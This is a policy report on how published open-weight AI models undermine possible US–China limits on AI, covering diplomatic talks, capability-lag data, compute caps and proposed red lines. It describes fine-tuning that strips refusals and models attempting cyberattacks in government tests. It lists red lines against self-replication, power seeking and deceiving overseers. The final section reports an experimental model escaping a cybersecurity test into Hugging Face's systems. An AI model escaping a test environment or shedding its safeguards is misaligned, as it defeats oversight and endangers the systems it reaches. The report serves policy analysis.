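# Open-weight AI models as an obstacle to US–China agreements on AI risk

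## What are open weights, and what have the United States and China agreed on AI?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone with the hardware can then download, run and modify the model. American and Chinese companies both publish such models, and many of the strongest now come from China. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments returned to formal talks on AI risks, two years after a first round in Geneva. Open weights complicate those talks because an agreement would restrain only the two governments and whoever they can command, not everyone else who can run a published model.

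### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

A language model turns one text into another through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The general pattern of that arithmetic is widely known. A good model differs from a useless one mainly in its weights, the billions of numbers used at each step. The weights start as random values. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual next word, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Engineers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This expensive process produces a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

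The developer of a closed model keeps the file. Customers send their questions to the company's servers and receive answers, so the company can watch the traffic, block a request, close an account, or repair and withdraw the model. Most of the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time, is closed. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China after the Beijing summit of May 2026, gave DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 as Chinese examples of open-weight models and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 as American ones. Once such a file is on other people's computers, its developer has no means of getting it back. (Journalists and officials often say "open-source" instead. Strictly, that term asks for more than the weights, such as the code used in training, but in reports about these talks it usually covers open-weight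 models.)

Publishing the weights also limits safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, or staff who look for suspicious accounts. A person who runs a downloaded copy at home leaves these out. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. These are included in the download, but fine-tuning can alter them.

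Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change what it does, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts better ones. Fine-tuning on other examples can weaken a model's refusals or add knowledge that its developer left out. Loke and Casper report that researchers with small computing budgets and varying expertise have improved open models and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and hacking.

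Some of a closed model's abilities can pass to an open model through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a large number of answers from a stronger one. The developer needs only the answers, not the stronger model's weights. A company can therefore keep its weights completely secure and still have some of its model's abilities copied into another developer's model. If that developer publishes its weights, those abilities become public.

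### Four things an agreement can limit

Politicians tend to speak of "guardrails" on AI, a term that leaves unclear what would be restricted. An agreement could limit how developers train models, which models they release, how the models behave, or what states do with them.

A training limit restricts how large or capable a model anyone may make. For example, the United States and China might forbid developers to use more than, say, 10^27 FLOP to train a single model. A release limit lets developers train any model but restricts which models' weights they may publish. It might ban publishing the weights of any model that, in tests, gave laypeople substantial help towards making a biological weapon. The developer could still sell access to that model as a closed service, with filters and monitoring.

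A behavioural red line is a rule about what AI systems must never do, whoever runs them. The usual example is a ban on systems copying themselves onto other computers without permission. A use commitment is a state's promise about its own conduct, such as leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to humans. Whether the state keeps that promise does not depend on which models exist or who has them.

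Open weights are difficult for the two governments to limit because others already hold copies. A limit on training or release would apply only to future models, not to files already in circulation. A red line would have to hold even for copies that third parties have modified, and a commitment on use would bind only the two states. National borders also do little to contain the models. Hugging Face, the largest Western site for distributing open models, is banned in China, yet Loke and Casper put the Chinese share of the models downloaded from it at 41 percent. They also report that open models trail the best closed models by only a few months, so the publicly available models keep improving. Even so, they consider open-weight models an unusually good starting point for two governments that distrust each other, because researchers anywhere can inspect published weights.

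### The talks from November 2023 to December 2026

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials from both sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The first concrete commitment came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz recalled in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. That pledge covered how the two countries' military commands use AI, but put no limit on any model.

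The two governments discussed AI again, and more broadly, in May 2026, when Donald Trump made a state visit to Beijing. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to the South China Morning Post. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Beijing has continued to use.

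According to American media reports summarised by Loke and Casper, the planned AI topics for the May summit were unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government had confirmed the list when they wrote. The item on open-source tools, as worded, places the danger with third parties who misuse a model and does not mention the companies that publish it. Talks on that item could lead to a limit on releases, or to police cooperation without any rule on release.

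Reuters reported on 21 July that an official AI dialogue was planned. Asia Times wrote that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would probably be the main topics of Xi's return visit.

On 20 September, four days before that visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He presented this as a channel of communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in a single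 sentence that the two teams had discussed AI, and did not mention the American proposal (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, carried by China Daily, 2026).

Beijing accepted the idea within a week. On 26 September, at the end of Xi's three days in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also gives November as the deadline.

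The White House described the outcomes in similar terms in its own fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The visible difference was in what each side called the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese ministry continued to write "AI", including in the title of the dialogue. This difference matters little while the two countries are only exchanging views, but it would matter more in an agreement that had to define which systems it covered.

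Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, which The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would take the dialogue forward. According to a longer version of the report, ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare their practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was the closest American officials had come to the question of release in their public statements about the dialogue, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices, not of agreeing that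 some models should stay unreleased.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. Relations over technology also worsened that week. On 16 November the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

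Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Before the meeting, Trump told the summit's leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). But later that day he told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to set at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (Zhang, HK01, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulation (Bloomberg, in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). At a press briefing on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails", adding "the two of us" (NPR, in KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He did not say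 what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated.

These statements are partly compatible. "Globalist" regulation suggests rules made by many countries or by an international body, not a bargain between two presidents. On that reading, Trump rejected multilateral rules but remained open to bilateral guardrails. However, he also ruled out "anything to control" the technology, which is hard to reconcile with guardrails of any sort, so neither remark supports firm conclusions.

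The Chinese readout of the meeting is firmer but short. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026) includes one sentence from Xi on AI, saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, prevent AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also reports that Trump listed "super intelligence", his own term, with agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Washington had not yet published its own readout when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* on 20 November.

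Bessent gave the American account on CNBC that day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Xinhua readout includes the general phrase about human control but doesn't mention military AI, which is the largest gap between the two governments' accounts. Late in November, neither side had publicly explained how the understanding would work, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

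It is uncertain whether the November round of the AI Dialogue took place. The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as that round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, but the Chinese readout mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. There is no known report of a separate session between officials in November, though one may have occurred. On 23 November Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, about how the two countries were proceeding with the dialogue and the channel. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the channel, and that its scope and operation were still unclear.

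Military contacts are better documented. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a crisis communications meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November and talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. At the beginning of December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

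Almost none of this concerns open weights. The Chinese readouts of 20 September and 19 November do not mention them. The passages on AI that reporters quoted from the September statements concern incidents, and risks and benefits in general. Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in November. The Korea Times listed the subjects of their joint statement as United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts. The only known link between the talks and open models is therefore the unconfirmed press report about the agenda in May. Washington does worry about Chinese models. On 20 November Bessent called some of them "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. The best defence he named was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

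## What can an agreement still limit once capable weights are public?

No agreement can limit the models already in circulation, so the two governments can limit only future ones. Some of the obvious rules would still allow publicly available models to keep getting more capable. How much is left to negotiate depends on how far the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones, and on how fast open developers catch up.

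### Why publication is final

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face on 27 July (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). During the eleven days in between, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model in that time and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A rule on releasing weights has to take effect before the upload, because neither Moonshot nor Beijing could have undone it afterwards.

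The files for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 total 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), so the whole model fits on an ordinary external hard drive. At least one private account on Hugging Face offers its own copy, with Moonshot's original description. Others have altered the model. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, for instance, is a compressed version that runs on a smaller server. Moonshot's licence permits use, modification and redistribution, with conditions mainly for large commercial hosts, TechInformed reported. Moonshot could sue a company that broke those conditions, but it cannot switch off the company's copy.

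A government could order Hugging Face to delete a model's page. That would stop new downloads from that page, but every existing copy would keep working, even on a machine with no internet connection. The government also would not know where to look for the copies. Cheung and Wang point out that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. They report that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. A search for exact duplicates would miss these, because fine-tuning and compression change the numbers in the file.

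A model's size can slightly limit how widely it is copied. QuantTrio complains on its page that very large models are expensive to host, and asks for donations towards storage. There may therefore be far fewer copies of Kimi K3 than of a model that fits on a phone. But a recall would have to reach every copy, because any that survived could be used to make more.

### How high the floor is, and how fast it rises

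The capability floor is the level of the best model already public. In mathematical terms it is the maximum of a list to which developers can add and from which nobody can delete. A weak new model leaves the maximum unchanged and a strong one raises it, but nothing lowers it. (The harm that a given level of capability does can still fall. A model that finds a certain kind of software flaw becomes less dangerous once programmers have repaired the flaws it can find.)

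Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Llama 2-70B, which Meta published in July 2023, scores 113. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152. Scores rose by about 14 points a year between each release and the next.

Epoch estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model then available and counted back to the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. Its previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

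The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If the open model must have a higher score outright, the lag is six months.

The stricter figure is more useful for an agreement. Epoch separately estimates that frontier performance has recently grown by 14 to 15 points a year, so a four-month lag should equal about five points. But Epoch measured a gap of eight points over the same period, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11, and eight points take six to seven months at that growth rate. A negotiator estimating when today's best closed performance will be public should therefore assume half a year or slightly more.

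Even that estimate may be too short. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, so those models have no score.

Governments have measured the lag most directly in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese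 company Z.ai, did as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On the simulated network it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

AISI warned against using these tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities, so the figures do not show how far open models trail in biology, for example. It also warned that the figures do not predict whether open models will soon match the latest advances. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded.

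The joint test of Kimi K3, published on 23 July, shows why the second warning matters. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, so the floor was about to rise again only a month after the previous record. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The best closed models ran code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41, while K3 did not do so on any.

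More recent measurements are close to the upper end of AISI's range. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, by then the strongest open model in that field. In September, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. These tests differ from AISI's, so the higher numbers do not show that the lag has grown. A Lyptus Research study, summarised by The Decoder, found a lag of 5.7 months on hacking tasks.

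A lag in months also does not show how much better the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), uses another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. The closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. The lag has also varied a good deal over the years. Open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of machine-learning problems. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

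The two governments could still limit the spread of capabilities that the best closed models have and open-weight models lack. In mid-2026 these included the hacking ability of Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI observed that OpenAI and Anthropic could restrict access to that ability because no open model yet had it.

### Freezing training while release stays free

If Washington and Beijing had frozen frontier training at the end of April 2026, nobody could have built a model stronger than the strongest that already existed, but developers could still have published the weights of any weaker model. On Epoch's index, the highest-scoring closed model at the time was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159, and the highest-scoring open model was Kimi K2.6, at 152, a gap of just under eight points before rounding.

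Under the freeze, the closed models would have stopped at 159. The open developers were still below that limit, so they would have continued at their usual rate of about 14 points a year and reached 159 in the first half of November. From then on, anyone with the hardware could have run a model as capable as the best closed model of April, without its developer's filters and monitoring.

Open developers might not have kept up that pace, because they learn from the best closed models, which would have stopped getting stronger. But closed developers forbidden to build anything stronger might have put their staff and chips into making the same capability cheaper, and such methods spread to other developers. Either way, open models would still have reached that capability, just at a different time.

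AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair systems before attackers have similar tools. Without a freeze, defenders have to keep preparing for stronger models. A freeze would still help them, because they would face a known, final level of capability and could keep improving their defences after it became public. It is therefore useful against dangers that defenders can eventually overcome, such as attacks on software that somebody can repair. It helps much less against dangers that have no good defence at the frozen level.

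Keeping the gap open also requires a release limit set below the training limit. If the two governments had banned the publication of any model scoring above 152, models in the last eight points below the training limit would have stayed on company servers. The agreement would then have depended on every developer able to reach 153 obeying the ban, since a single upload would have permanently raised the floor.

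### What efficiency does to a limit in FLOP

An index score is hard to write into a treaty because developers know a model's score only after they have trained it. Most proposals therefore limit the computation used in training, which developers know in advance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a limit but concedes that it would not pause progress, even if it were below what developers commonly use. Better training data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

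The size of the effect depends on how fast efficiency grows. The working assumption here is a threefold gain each year. Moonshot AI claims a gain of the same order in *Kimi K3*, its published description of the model, which states that the design is about 2.5 times as efficient as that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. If the limit is *C* FLOP, after *t* years a developer who stays within it gets the result that would have taken *C* × 3^*t* FLOP on the day of signing. To hold results constant, the parties would have to reduce the limit to *C* ÷ 3^*t*. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the numbers are as follows.

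| Years after signing | What 10^27 FLOP achieves, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Limit that would hold results constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Within about two years, the limit allows the equivalent of ten times what the negotiators agreed to. Finke envisages the parties raising the limit in steps as AI becomes safer to develop. On the assumption used here, they would first have to cut it by two thirds every year just to keep its effect constant. Chip tracking, on which the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies, would not help with this, because it measures how much computation takes place and not how good the resulting model is.

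Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train V4-Pro, one of the leading open models of April 2026. That is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP limit, so the limit would not have constrained DeepSeek. If training efficiency tripled every year, a developer using the same amount of compute could, in a little over four years, match a model that took 10^27 FLOP when the agreement was signed, and publish it without breaking the agreement. A limit that restrained open developers today would have to be around 10^25 FLOP. That is several times lower than Epoch's (speculative) estimate for GPT-5 and a fiftieth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, so American companies would have to stop training at their current scale.

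If the two governments had capped training computation at GPT-4's level in March 2023, Moonshot could still have trained and published Kimi K2.5, a more capable model, in January 2026. GPT-4, the best model in the world when it was released, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than a quarter as much, and scores 148. Better algorithms explain only part of the difference. Recent models also do more computing while they answer, and some developers may have learned from the outputs of stronger models. A limit on training computation covers neither of these sources of progress. A strict limit might, however, slow efficiency research if researchers need very large experiments to find the best methods.

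### What raises the floor when nobody trains a larger model

Fine-tuning, the most familiar of them, uses so little computation that a limit set for large training runs would not cover it, and a limit low enough to cover it would also apply to universities and small firms worldwide. It mostly adds knowledge or skill in one field, which is what someone with a single harmful purpose would want.

Better tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 43.5 percent without tools and 56.0 percent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On a set of hard visual problems, its score rose from 23 to 41 percent when it could write and run small programs. Not every change helps this much. On one software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own software for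 managing long tasks and 67.3 with a simple alternative. Still, anyone can write new tools for an old model, and a freeze on training would give programmers a reason to do so.

Users can also let the model compute for longer. Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work. With a limit of two million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write), OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of 3.1 hours, The Decoder reported. With ten million tokens and the same weights, it could complete tasks of 10.5 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but the method doesn't require one, and whoever runs an open model alone decides how long it works. Tests with a fixed token limit, including most of those above, will therefore underestimate what a model can do for a user who lets it run longer.

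Distillation matters most in the months after a freeze, because the frozen closed models would still answer customers' questions and open developers could still train on the answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder wrote that Kimi K3's weak hacking results lend the accusation some support. By Moonshot's own figures, K3 comes close to Claude Fable 5 in ordinary software engineering, scoring 67.5 against 70.0 on the test just mentioned, but the government testers found it far behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws. Distillation could explain this gap, because closed services block many requests about hacking, so a developer who copied their answers would collect many about ordinary programming and few about hacking. But a company that put less effort into hacking would get the same pattern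 of results, so they are not proof of distillation.

If distillation works this way, closed companies have some influence over which abilities reach the floor. An ability they offer to everybody will probably pass into open models before long, while one they restrict to a few vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is harder to copy. The two governments could agree to support such restrictions without any rule about open weights. Some American opinion favors more distillation, however. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the leading closed companies sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers to help them compete with Chinese ones. Distillation under these agreements would be lawful, but it would also raise the floor.

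### Who can actually run the weights

So far, "the floor" has meant what anybody could do. A serious objection is that weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and the best open models have become very large.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot publishes them at a precision of four bits each, or half a byte:

2.8 × 10^12 weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The format adds a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes, close to the 1.56 terabytes Willison reported for the files. All of this should be in fast memory while the model runs, along with room for the text it is processing. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the next token may use different weights, so the rest must be readily accessible. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory,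 so it would take about fifty of them to hold the model.

In practice, running the model takes a specialised server. Moonshot's page lists a Dell machine built around Nvidia's B300 chips, eight of which have over two terabytes of memory in total. QuantTrio's compression reduces most of the weights to 2.5 bits each, which brings the total to under 0.9 terabytes by the same calculation. The model then fits on eight of the older H200 chips, though compression this heavy usually reduces quality somewhat. Either machine is expensive but much smaller than a data centre, and a university department, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could own one.

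People who can accept slower output can use cheaper hardware. In July 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a report that Kimi K2, which has one trillion weights, ran at a usable speed on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each. In theory, four such machines could hold Kimi K3.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, argues that a threat requires more than a model. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), which tries to explain why Beijing has allowed these releases, he writes that the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, it had a new model, a team of skilled security experts and the computing resources of a leading AI company. An attacker would need all of these, and a motive. Webster asks whether there are groups that have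 the skill, the computers and the wish to attack China, and lack only a better open model, and he answers, "Maybe and maybe not."

An engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) put the case more firmly. He or she told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the best Chinese models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one actor that has it, the United States, already has stronger models. Zhipu publishes such models, so its engineers have an interest in this conclusion. The argument also addresses only threats to the Chinese state, and a hospital or a small business is much easier to harm.

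How far the objection holds depends on the use. Some uses need a data centre because they involve running thousands of copies of a model at once. Examples include a company serving millions of customers, a government reading all of a country's private messages, or an attacker probing every bank in Europe in the same week. Training a new frontier model takes even more computing power. Having the weights removes little of the difficulty of these uses, and governments can still find and regulate the data centres they require.

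Other harmful uses need only one copy of a model for a short time. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs answers to perhaps a few hundred questions, and someone breaking into one company needs one attack that works. Neither has to own a server, because many firms rent out open models by the token. AISI calculated that an attempt on The Last Ones, a simulated network, with the full budget of 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the testers gave the model its first foothold, so a real company with decent security would be a harder target.

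Epoch's 29 October report describes a more realistic test. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before their users receive the update. Aiden Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model used them to find the flaws and write working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click by the victim.

Results like this also weaken Webster's argument about skill, because attackers need less expertise of their own as public models gain more. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, seem to have drawn this conclusion. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their joint June warning as an admission that nobody can now confine strong hacking ability to people with good intentions.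 Motive is the only element on Webster's list that better models don't change, and a lack of it may be the main reason there has been less harm than the test results would suggest.

The hardware requirement is falling as well. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion weights that roughly equals DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, on a test of Korean office work, though this is the developer's own result on a single kind of task. More generally, Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that continues, a use that takes an eight-chip server in 2026 will take a single card in 2027 or 2028, but uses that depend on thousands of simultaneous copies will still need a large building and a lot of electricity.

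## Can a rule about how AI systems behave bind a model that anyone can modify?

A behavioural red line forbids particular acts without restricting what developers build, which is its appeal when the capability floor is rising. It depends on someone making the model obey. The company that runs a closed model can do this, but with an open-weight model the job falls to whoever has a copy, and they may want the model to do what the rule forbids.

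### What the proposals forbid

Twenty-four experts on AI and its governance signed a list of five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. They met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior Western and Chinese researchers. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. The table paraphrases the list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

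| Red line | What no AI system should do | What the wording restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | An ability |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence | Conduct |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Mainly an effect on users |
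| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | An ability |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it would or could cross the other lines | An ability |

Testers can check for an ability before a developer publishes the weights, because every unmodified copy will have it. How a copy behaves depends on who runs it, what they ask of it and which tools they attach, so nobody can determine that in advance. Most of the Beijing list concerns what a system can do, so it suits open models better than the phrase "behavioural red line" suggests.

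The line on replication allows a system to copy itself if a human approves and helps, but the signatories did not specify which human. Once weights are public, anyone who downloads them could give that approval, including a criminal who wants the model to spread. Xi likewise did not specify which humans when he said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control.

For enforcement, IDAIS proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that they could restrict the distribution of dangerous systems as well as their operation. Developers would have to show convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines.

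The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2. The organisers don't endorse a particular list of red lines, but they give examples. Some would limit how people use AI, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to it. Others would apply to the systems themselves, such as bans on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure and on developing systems that nobody can immediately terminate once meaningful human control is lost.

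The termination rule is the hardest to apply to open weights. If "system" means a single copy, an ordinary open model complies, because whoever runs the copy can switch it off. If it means the model as a whole, every open-weight model violates the rule as soon as it is published, because nobody can terminate all the copies. A treaty that adopted this wording would either ban open-weight releases or leave them unaffected, depending on how "system" was interpreted.

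Governments have since issued their own texts, but none lists forbidden behaviours. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 with the backing of 22 political leaders, but neither the United States nor China signed it. The leaders asked companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also asked UN members to consider an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds, which they did not specify.

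French President Emmanuel Macron obtained a second text at a meeting on 9 November, and unlike the first, it deals with open weights. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, as published on Government.nl (2026), developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control". That qualification let Mistral AI, which publishes weights, and Hugging Face, which distributes them, sign without promising anything about copies on other people's computers. The developers also acknowledged the risk that people will remove safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they did not commit to any particular measure.

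The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). On that timetable, the Global Call's deadline will pass without an agreement.

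### The missing operator

A rule on behaviour works through an operator who can monitor the system, correct it, suspend it and answer for what it does. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Because OpenAI was running the model, the company could stop it, study the logs and explain itself to governments. If an unknown person had been running a downloaded model, Hugging Face would first have had to identify them.

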